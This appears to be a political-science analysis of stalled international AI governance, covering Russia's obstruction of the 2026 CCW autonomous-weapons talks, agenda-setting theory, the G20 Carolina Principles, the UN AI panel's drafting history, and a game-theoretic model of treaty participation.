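Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so none of these plans came up. It demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed it, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays reporting by the German news agency DPA. Six hours later the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, was still looking for a solution. States spent much of the week in informal closed-door talks, which gave Russia much of what it had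 asked for. On the last day Egypt, which is not a party to the CCW, protested loudly that the talks were excluding several non-parties.

Russia's objection to observers is weak evidence that it meant to stop a treaty. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and a state worried about that would object whatever the conference was about to decide. Russia says it had also pressed the point at meetings on other CCW protocols. That concern is less able to explain its conduct on Thursday, when Russian delegates repeatedly demanded edits to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a reworking of news agency reports. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians were deliberately stalling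 and not acting in good faith.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed as time ran out. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan. But the wording he reports for Friday afternoon matches a draft seen by the news agency AFP.

| When | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
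|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
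| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption | A treaty was no longer the expected result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing on whether the instrument would bind |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

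The last stage of the talks was held in a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes delegates crowding around the Russian representative shortly before midnight. Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told journalists that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". The view is understandable, but stating it publicly showed any opponent that the majority would settle for very little.

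Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. In a student bargaining experiment by Glozman and colleagues, sending someone without authority to sign was a mark of insincerity, but a real delegate may be telling the truth about his instructions. Either way, Russia had already said in September that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions", so its refusal was policy rather than an oversight in Moscow.

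The final verb, "elaborate", which Yeni Şafak gave as "develop", does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. The word "instrument" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. The loss of "protocol" still matters, because supporters now have to win agreement on legal force at a later meeting, again by consensus. The result is a modest advance on the 2021 mandate, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of elaborating "possible measures".

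### Would Russian silence have produced a treaty mandate?

Whether Russia was pivotal depends on which text it would have let through. Løvold names only Russia as refusing the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at two on Saturday morning. A few hours earlier, an anonymous diplomat had told AFP that the conference was very close to agreeing to negotiate something and that only one delegation was actively opposing it. If both accounts are right, Russia was pivotal on those words.

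The American statement in September supports this. The US delegate said that the group would need more time, more sessions and specialist subgroups "regardless of the words of a future mandate". A government that planned to fight over the verb "negotiate" would probably not have said this. The United States would also have risked little by accepting the word, since the negotiation would have run by consensus and it could have vetoed the result.

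A mandate to negotiate new binding prohibitions was unlikely even if Russia had stayed silent. The supporters had given up the word "protocol" before two o'clock, and Løvold says they did so to win over the United States as well as Russia. If either the United States or Israel, which also opposed binding rules, would have objected, Russia's silence would not have secured those prohibitions. But the United States might have accepted Friday afternoon's "framework protocol", which would have been binding but would mostly have restated existing law. Russian silence would therefore probably have led to a mandate to negotiate, and possibly a mandate for such a treaty.

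Russia could not have blocked every route to negotiations, even inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the parties for their views. If a majority agree (65 of the 128), he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. By September, 70 parties had said they supported moving to negotiations, five more than the majority required.

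Several things may have held them back. Some states may have supported negotiations that included the major powers but been unwilling to start without them. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject outside the convention. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could claim a veto at the end. Still, the majority has a way to start negotiations and hasn't used it, so it shares some responsibility for the delay. One European diplomat told The Guardian that the political will to regulate these weapons had never matched the urgency. A year earlier, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) had similarly concluded that states shared some common ground but needed more political will and leadership to make progress.

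### The quieter opponents

Meyer suggested that Russia did not stand alone and that other countries were behind it. "Nobody's innocent," he said. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, the Guardian reported that the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. None of the six was among the five states that voted against October's resolution.

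These states don't all fit the description equally well. The UK, Japan and South Korea had joined the United States in a 2024 proposal for draft articles based on existing humanitarian law (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024). The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that in September's debate on the next mandate, Japan and South Korea asked to continue discussions and the UK asked for a way forward that preserves consensus. None of the three called for negotiations. Their preference was on the public record, so their opposition was quiet but not hidden. Turkey did not speak in that debate.

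The evidence conflicts on what France and Germany wanted. The American broadcaster NPR, as cited by International Business Times UK, counts both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. France told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, and in November it promoted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, so a reporter could fairly count it as a supporter or an opponent. Germany spoke in September of a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be legally binding, and neither country's statements suggest that it was preparing a veto.

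India is more likely to have been a silent opponent. Human Rights Watch named it as one of the four blockers in 2021, and in September 2026 India asked for a mandate with enough time to "continue deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Reports from the November conference do not mention an Indian objection. India may have changed its mind or seen no reason to speak while Russia was holding up the text.

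A country that prefers a non-binding text would also not necessarily veto a binding one. If all six countries on The Guardian's list would have objected alongside Russia, the United States and Israel, each of the nine would score only 1/9 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but that is a large assumption. France and the UK both stressed that they would work for a mandate everyone could accept, and governments that care about the forum's reputation may complain but let a text pass. Nobody can be sure without seeing how they act when Russia drops its objection, which it never did in November.

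China's position is different, because observers disagree about which side it is on. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the 40 countries calling for new law, with the qualification "on use only". A ban of that kind would leave China free to develop and build the weapons. It abstained in October 2026. In November, according to The Guardian, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Its September statement called for "consensus-based negotiations" on the next mandate, not on a treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The ambiguity lets China take credit for backing new rules as long as other states prevent them, without saying which rules it would accept. No published account shows China objecting to the November mandate, so there is no good reason to call it a blocker.

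### The case against a treaty, and the replies

Russia mainly argues that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, already applies in full to autonomous weapons. In September its delegate said he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and argued that these weapons can reduce harm in war. The United States accepts that the law needs clarifying but has preferred to clarify it in a non-binding text, which it said in 2021 would help to show what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour.

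The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses its reply on how the law works in practice. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm. But in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC points out that people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC told the September meeting that the experts' report restates general principles but lacks the operational guidance that developers and users need. Austria added that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. These replies make a good case for more detailed rules, but a weaker one for making the rules binding, which is where Washington and the treaty's supporters disagree.

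A second group of states argues that a treaty would be premature. Singapore said a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons, and the United States listed legal questions that the experts had not had time to resolve. Norway replied that delegates can settle open questions during negotiations while specialists meet in parallel, as they did when the CCW negotiated on explosive remnants of war.

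One issue the United States listed as unfinished was when and how states should review a weapon after modifying it. According to Ireland, the chair's June draft covered such reviews, but the passage was removed during the final deliberations. Human Rights Watch names the United States among the states that weakened the report but does not list this passage among the cuts. If American delegates helped remove it, they were partly responsible for the shortage of time.

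These reasons may all be sincere, but governments that expect to lead in a weapon also have a motive to resist limits on it. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy commits the country to dominating autonomous weapons. States that oppose a ban differ in what they want instead, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) observes. Russia wanted discussion to continue without producing new rules, while the United States offered a plan with an end date and a non-binding final product. Calling both of them blockers hides this difference, which could matter before 2028 because a government with its own plan has something to bargain with.

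### How far the case applies to frontier AI

In any forum that decides by consensus, a single government could obstruct talks on frontier AI in the same way, by contesting the agenda, the participation of observers and the choice of verb in the text. Supporters would then face the same decision as the deadline approached.

The countries with the power to stop an effective agreement on frontier AI would probably differ from those that can stop one on autonomous weapons. Russia could hold up the CCW, but it has little of the computing power behind frontier AI. An agreement on frontier AI could therefore go ahead without Russia and lose little of its coverage, but it would lose most of its coverage without the United States. The objections would differ too, because a government that resists a weapons treaty can argue that a century and a half of humanitarian law is enough, while no comparable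 body of international law governs how a company trains or releases an AI model.

The weapons talks also had a draft, thirty days of expert meetings and a majority on record before Russia refused to accept a verb. Governments have not brought a treaty on frontier AI that far in any consensus forum, so no state has yet had to veto one in public.

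## Keeping AI rules off the agenda

Governments don't need to veto a proposal that never reaches a negotiation. Rules for frontier AI may have stayed out of negotiations because most governments have more urgent business, or because some governments acted to keep anyone from proposing them. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these explanations apart, mostly using evidence from American cities, and their arguments also apply to the G20 and the UN.

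### The second face of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals won in contested decisions on matters such as urban redevelopment and schools. Different people won on different subjects, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Researchers who shared this view became known as pluralists.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl's method begins too late. People exercise power when they win an open dispute, but also when they strengthen values and procedures that limit public debate to subjects that don't threaten them. In their example, a professor decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing there, so the minutes would show no disagreement. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no one to support him, or assume that a committee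 would shelve his proposal.

*Decisions and Nondecisions*, published the following year, describes what can stop a grievance from becoming an issue: dominant values, the accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and force. It distinguishes stopping a grievance in this way from deciding not to act on it. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects it has made a decision, which Dahl's method would have recorded.

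They later narrowed their definition of a non-decision. In the 1963 article, a bias built into institutions was enough, even if nobody acted to protect it. *Power and Poverty* (1970), a study of Baltimore, defined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. When explaining why agreements stall, only non-decisions in the later sense count as blocking, because only they require someone to act.

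### Two steel towns in Indiana

Matthew Crenson tested the idea in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. The main difference Crenson found was that US Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago's industry was split among several companies.

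US Steel's managers mostly avoided taking a position on an air pollution ordinance, and the company did not campaign against one. Crenson concluded that its reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from raising the subject. When campaigners in Gary finally drafted an ordinance, they took the company's likely reaction into account. Crenson then used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

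The two towns also differed in their party politics, so comparing them alone can't isolate the effect of US Steel. The larger survey helps with this, although it measures power by what local leaders believed about it. But power also keeps issues off the agenda through those beliefs. A diplomat who expects Washington to reject a proposal on frontier AI may never draft one, even if Washington never learns that the diplomat considered it.

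### Lukes and the shaping of wants

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that this account was incomplete. The silent professor knows that he has a grievance, but Lukes thought the most effective use of power prevents people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they know and want until they accept the existing order. He called this the third dimension of power. The first two are winning open decisions and keeping issues off the agenda.

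An analyst who uses this idea has to say what people would want if nobody had shaped their preferences. Lukes thought this could be done for Gary, because people would presumably rather not breathe poisonous air if they could avoid it without losing their jobs. It is much harder to say what a government would really want from frontier AI rules. A strict treaty might make a country without AI companies safer but reduce its access to cheap models, and well-informed officials could disagree about which matters more. An analyst who applies the third dimension to such a government risks replacing its judgement with their own.

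### The pluralists' objection

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, asked which of the countless things that never happen deserve an explanation. Raymond Wolfinger developed the criticism in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), arguing that people stay out of politics for many reasons unrelated to anyone's power. Nobody can observe a non-event directly, so a researcher who claims that power kept people from making a demand needs a theory of their interests, and that theory may only reflect the researcher's own politics.

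Crenson's design addresses part of this by comparing towns. If a town has no ordinance but its neighbor, with the same smoke, has one, the difference needs explaining. Bachrach and Baratz addressed another part by pointing out that suppression usually leaves traces, such as a private complaint, a paragraph cut from a draft, or a would-be sponsor who gives up and later explains why. They also accepted a limit in *Power and Poverty*: a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with how things are.

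Showing that an AI rule was suppressed requires evidence that someone wanted the rule and that someone else's conduct or reputation kept it from reaching a decision. If the only evidence is that a forum discussed other subjects, the rule could equally well have been a low priority.

### How states keep a subject off an international agenda

The host of a meeting can easily keep a subject off the agenda, because it has the most influence over the topics and the guests. In late June 2026, negotiators met in Washington to work on the declaration for December's G20 summit. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources*, cites two anonymous delegation members who said that the United States, the host, wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender. It preferred subjects such as immigration, terrorism and foreign investment.

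The United States has also left the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank off the summit's guest list, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026), so the UN Secretary-General, who has called for a global system of AI governance, will not be there to raise the subject. But *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) links the exclusion of the two financial institutions to a general effort to shorten an agenda that Washington considers unwieldy, a motive unrelated to AI.

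A narrow mandate can keep a subject off the agenda without any action by the host. When a delegate raises a subject outside the mandate, the chair can rule the intervention out of order, and nobody has to argue against the proposal itself. States can also move a subject to a weaker forum, where its supporters can discuss it but not decide anything. Diplomats have respectable reasons for both tactics. A forum that covers everything rarely finishes anything, and reluctant governments may attend a discussion only if it won't lead to decisions.

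Reframing AI changes which ministers attend talks and what they consider a success. When AI is treated as a question of economic growth rather than security, commerce ministers discuss how to speed up its use instead of other officials discussing how to control it. Hosts of the AI summits have shifted their themes in a similar way.

Finally, governments can adopt a principle against new institutions. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, calls this argument procedural, because Washington was asking others not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules of its own. Stan adds that G20 language isn't binding, but national governments cite it when they act at home. A minister who later proposes an AI regulator would have to explain why the country is departing from a principle it had endorsed.

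### What the United States asked the G20 for

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development. On the first day, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that countries signing the Carolina Principles agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI and to concentrate on "novel" situations. He did not give reporters a copy of the principles, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*.

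The published text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) does not mention new regulatory bodies. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard described it as calling on members to avoid creating them, but the nearest provisions are milder. Ministers "aim to" apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", and to focus any new regulation on considerations that existing law cannot adequately address. A government could still set up an AI regulator and argue that existing law cannot adequately address frontier models.

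The United States may have asked for a ban on new bodies and dropped it to get agreement, or it may never have put the request in writing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) summarises the principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen commercialisation and enable trusted adoption. If the administration had persuaded the EU and China to renounce new AI regulators, it would probably have said so there.

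### What the ministers agreed instead

The principles still make rules for frontier AI less likely to come up. Journalists and officials described them as guidelines on AI, but the text refers throughout to "emerging technologies" and never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Ministers agreed that governments should learn from how mature technologies developed under earlier policies. The case for special rules on frontier models depends on the claim that they are new in important ways, and Kratsios told the delegates that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

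The word "safety" does not appear either, though the text refers several times to risk and to secure, trustworthy technology. Ministers agreed to consider the benefits lost by delaying adoption when they evaluate regulation. That is reasonable, since people can die when a medical tool is delayed, but the text includes no commitment to estimate the harm from adopting something too early.

On international rules, ministers called on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" while allowing "engagement in international discussions", and promised to promote voluntary cooperation. The text does not forbid a treaty, but a government that wanted one could cite little of it in support. The longer ministerial statement that the G20 (2026) issued alongside the principles repeats the sentence on sovereignty and encourages members to enhance international cooperation "in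 using AI".

Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, a G20 text on AI stressed multilateral cooperation and "global AI governance" with meaningful participation by developing countries. It also recalled the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The Chapel Hill documents include neither the phrase nor the reference to the compact. Both disappeared after the host changed, which is the kind of evidence Bachrach and Baratz would look for, although drafters of a text on all emerging technologies would have less reason to mention an AI process.

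### Why every member could accept the principles

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 members had endorsed the principles. The document itself is written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Kratsios said that China had signed. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, so China's reasons can only be inferred.

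The simplest explanation is that signing committed China to very little. The principles are non-binding, governments may apply them "in a flexible manner", and most of the provisions on regulation are qualified. China could also welcome the sentence on sovereignty, which it could cite if other countries criticised how it controls AI at home. In July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. A clear G20 principle against new AI institutions would have been awkward for that project, but the final text has none. Xi was also due to meet Trump within weeks, and a dispute over a voluntary document would have been poor preparation for that meeting.

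The EU could sign for similar reasons. Ministers recognised each member's legal framework and agreed to respect commitments to fundamental freedoms. In their longer statement, they also accepted "risk-based approaches", like the one in the EU's AI Act. After the meeting, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued that American safeguards often address the same concerns as European ones, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026).

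The American government was also divided over its own policy. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the administration was still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, while it urged other countries to hold off. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that he opposed a new regulator because many existing laws already apply to AI. Because the administration might soon create such a body, it had a reason not to insist on a clause against them.

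G20 leaders have not yet adopted the principles and will not meet until 14 and 15 December.

### Did the G20 suppress a demand for frontier rules?

A White House official announced in advance that the United States would discourage new regulators, which leaves little doubt about what it wanted. Most diplomatic records contain weaker evidence of intent. But a new regulator is only one way to govern frontier AI, and the announcement does not prove that the United States was also blocking any other proposal.

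Other participants wanted more than they got. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", and Virkkunen said governments should work together to prepare for attacks by rogue AI models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. But no published account shows a member proposing that the G20 adopt a rule on frontier AI. Canada and the EU may have bargained for more and settled for the repeated words "secure" and "trustworthy" in return for their agreement.

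The successive drafts of the principles would help show whether they are a case of suppression. They would be if a member had proposed common testing of frontier models and the American chair had removed the proposal. If no draft contained such a proposal, the analyst would have to ask officials whether they had considered making one and why they had not.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI, which will allow another test similar to Crenson's comparison of two towns. The membership will be almost the same, so if rules for frontier AI quickly attract wide support, the American presidency was probably keeping them off the agenda. If other members show little interest, the better explanation is that the rules were a low priority. The comparison will be imperfect because AI will have changed by then, and a serious incident could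 put the subject on the agenda under any host.

### What the UN mandate leaves out

The UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, have a much fuller drafting record. The UN General Assembly created them through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Assembly records show that members adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

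The resolution limits both bodies to "the non-military domain". The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also write shorter briefs. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside other UN conferences, and its co-chairs write a summary. After the second meeting, the co-chairs are to hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The UN supports both bodies from existing resources and voluntary donations.

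The Dialogue can discuss frontier AI, because the first of its seven subjects, safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, covers the most capable civilian models. But the mandate provides no way to turn that discussion into a rule. The military exclusion also affects frontier AI, because armed forces can use the same model as a bank or a hospital. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned during the negotiations that the exclusion could leave out many such dual-use systems.

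### How negotiators arrived at those limits

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and published a first draft in March 2025, summarised in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. That draft already described the Dialogue as a place for discussion and exchange. The requirement that the panel's report be non-prescriptive came on 4 June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

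The same draft, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), introduced the non-military limit by citing the Global Digital Compact, which governments had already confined to civilian matters. Later drafts tightened the limit. In the 24 June draft the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, and by the 17 July draft the activities of both bodies "are limited to" it.

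The provision on what should follow the Dialogue changed most, based on a comparison of the United Nations drafts of June and July with the earlier and final versions.

| Version | What was to follow the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 24 June 2025 | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before that review |
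| 17 July 2025 | A negotiated declaration, which companies and other participants could also endorse |
| 26 August 2025 (adopted) | Consultations on "common understandings", as an input to the review |

The plan became more ambitious in June and less ambitious afterwards, so someone must have asked for a resolution and someone else must have objected to it. The drafts don't show who did either. In a letter of 4 June, the two lead negotiators told UN members that they had combined governments' proposed edits with compromise wording of their own. A list of each country's proposed edits between 24 June and 26 August would be the best evidence of whether any state was blocking.

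Even the strongest version would have produced only a recommendation, and the negotiators replaced it with something weaker. None of the versions in the table provides for a treaty.

The known objections also cannot be explained simply as powerful states suppressing regulation. The G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, said in June that it could not support the draft as it stood. It wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws, and a central role for governments. In the 4 June draft, the item on capacity read only "capacity gaps". By 24 June it covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, and negotiators had added a separate paragraph on capacity-building. These governments apparently moved their own priority up the agenda.

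Global Partners Digital, which wanted stronger protection of human rights, also urged negotiators to steer the Dialogue away from outcomes negotiated only by states. It worried that companies, researchers and campaigners would have no say. The July draft partly addressed this by letting companies, campaigners and other participants endorse the declaration. Some pressure against a purely intergovernmental text therefore came from people who wanted better AI governance.

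States first opposed the panel openly when the Assembly had to choose its members. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote shows that the United States objected to the panel but could not stop it under majority rule. No state had asked for a vote the previous summer, when the panel's mandate was weakened, so there is no voting record to show who weakened it.

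### What the July 2026 Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Sessions covered opportunities, the divide between richer and poorer countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Governments did not negotiate a text, and negotiating one was not part of the mandate.

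The panel's preliminary report covered the risks of advanced AI, including the slow progress of methods for controlling it. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The resolution already barred prescriptive reports, but their explanation suggests that they might have made the same choice without that rule. The lack of recommendations therefore doesn't prove that the mandate prevented the panel from making them.

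In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants took a positive view, partly because the panel had extended the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the meeting abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. This doubt resembles the situation in Gary, where people expected a powerful company to object and adjusted their plans. But the doubt may also have been accurate, and when a diplomat avoids a hopeless proposal, it does not necessarily mean that anyone has exercised power over them.

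### Why governments put capacity-building first

Before the Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. If governments wanted training and computing power more than safety rules, the emphasis on capacity in Geneva reflected their choice and didn't require anyone to keep safety rules off the agenda.

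The ranking is limited evidence of governments' priorities, because respondents could choose both capacity-building and safety. The question, as reproduced in the submission in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), let them select up to four priorities from the resolution's seven subjects. Suppose that 100 governments replied, and that 85 selected capacity-building and 80 selected safety. In this hypothetical case, capacity-building would rank first even though four out of five governments had asked for urgent action on safety.

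The list also had no option for military AI or for binding rules on frontier models. A government that cared most about either had to choose the closest option and explain its choice in the next question, which was open-ended. The choices governments made from the list therefore reflect the limits of the mandate as well as what they wanted. Reading the open-ended answers would show whether many governments asked for something not on the list.

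Developing countries have good reasons of their own to put AI access and capacity first. The panel's report found that countries are divided by unequal capacity to influence AI development as well as by unequal access, and it counted governance capacity as part of the problem. A ministry without technical staff can't check a company's safety tests or enforce a treaty, so a government might put capacity first because it wants safety rules to work. Followers of Lukes might say that these countries have learned to want a technology whose makers profit from selling it, but a government's decision to put capacity first is no reason to think that anyone misled it.

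### Suppressed or ranked lower at the UN?

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* went further, proposing a framework with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common approach to evaluating frontier models. But the proposal came from a university research centre, and a proposal needs a government to sponsor it in a UN negotiation. The published 2025 drafts contain no provision on frontier models that an opponent could have deleted.

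The evidence therefore better supports low priority than suppression as the reason frontier rules were absent from the agenda. There is stronger evidence that the Dialogue was deliberately denied the power to produce any agreed text, because negotiators wrote a resolution into the plan in June 2025 and had removed it by mid-July. Whoever removed it may have wanted to prevent rules, keep non-governmental groups involved, or finish the talks by the end of the summer.

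The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should provide better evidence. Its co-chairs have to consult governments on priority areas, so a government that wants common testing of frontier models will have an obvious chance to ask for it. If one does and the item disappears from a later draft, researchers will still need to find out who objected. If none does, officials in countries that have called for such testing elsewhere will be best placed to explain why. Some may say they had other priorities, and others that they expected Washington or Beijing to refuse.

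## How agreements fail when nobody blocks them

Governments can all want an agreement and still not get one, even if none of them objects to it or weakens the draft. This can happen when each government must accept the burdens of joining without knowing whether enough others will join too.

### The joining game

Suppose ten states are considering an agreement to test frontier models before release. If at least six join, each of the ten gains 5 units of benefit, even if it stays out, because safer models benefit everyone. A state that joins loses 2 units whether or not the agreement succeeds.

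If no state joins, every state gets 0. A state that joined alone would end up with -2, so no state has a reason to go first. If exactly six join, each member gets 5 - 2 = 3 and each outsider gets 5. A member that left would reduce the group to five and get 0 instead of 3. An outsider that joined would give up 2 for a benefit it already has. Both outcomes are therefore stable, meaning no state can do better by changing only its own decision. No other number of members is stable. With one to five members, each loses 2 and gains nothing, so any of them would do better by leaving. With seven or more, any member could leave and still get the benefit.

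All ten states are better off with six members than with none, but membership may still stay at zero. Several states would have to join at the same time, and they would first have to agree on who joins. There are 210 possible groups of six, and every state would rather be one of the four outsiders.

Expecting other states to join doesn't solve the problem. A state's decision to join affects the result only if exactly five others join, so its expected gain from joining is 5 times the probability that exactly five others join, minus 2. It should join only if it thinks that probability is above 40%. If it considers the other nine equally likely to join and their decisions independent, the probability is highest when each joins with probability 5/9, and even then it is only about 26%. A state that can't tell which of the others will join should therefore stay out.

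Treaties that need a minimum number of ratifications partly solve this. If members have no obligations until six states have ratified, the first state to ratify no longer risks a payoff of -2. But it gains nothing by ratifying alone, so all ten states may still wait. The minimum also doesn't reduce the work of drafting the treaty, which somebody has to do much earlier.

The game assumes that the ten states are alike, which describes frontier AI poorly. Suppose the agreement works only if the United States joins, and the United States values it at 1 instead of 5. The United States would have to give up 2 to gain 1, so it would not join, and communication among the other nine would not help. The agreement would fail even though no state blocked it and the states did not fail to coordinate.

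Experts disagree about whether countries would gain from an international AI agreement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, expects evidence of risk to bring governments together. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argues that an agreement would serve each country's own interests, because each wants the others to follow rules too. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks it is a basic mistake to treat AI governance as a coordination problem. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that no large AI power has much to gain from a deal that the other large powers could accept.

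### Policy areas with no agreement

Political scientists call the rules and institutions that states accept in a policy area a regime. In *International Nonregimes* (2007), Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues use "nonregime" for an area where a problem crosses borders but states have no multilateral agreement to coordinate their policies. They argue that researchers have concentrated on regimes and neglected cases where none formed. This makes it hard to identify what causes regimes to form. If scientists agreed about the danger before every successful environmental treaty, their consensus may look decisive even if it was just as common where no treaty followed.

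Dimitrov had already studied one such area in *Confronting Nonregimes* (2002), which asks why there is no treaty on coral reefs. He emphasises that researchers knew reefs were deteriorating but knew much less about how the loss of reefs in one country harms others. Without that knowledge, governments had little reason to treat reefs as a shared problem.

Frontier AI is close to a nonregime, although the Council of Europe's convention covers AI more generally. It differs from coral reefs because a model trained in one country can obviously be used to cause harm in another. But governments know much less about how likely or serious that harm would be.

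### Why governments wait

The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, calls the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The report says progress could plateau or accelerate dramatically, so a minister may reasonably want to know more before accepting a costly rule. But it also warns that test results don't reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, so another year of testing may not settle the question. The UN's scientific panel has warned that governments that wait for certainty may act only after serious harm has occurred, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

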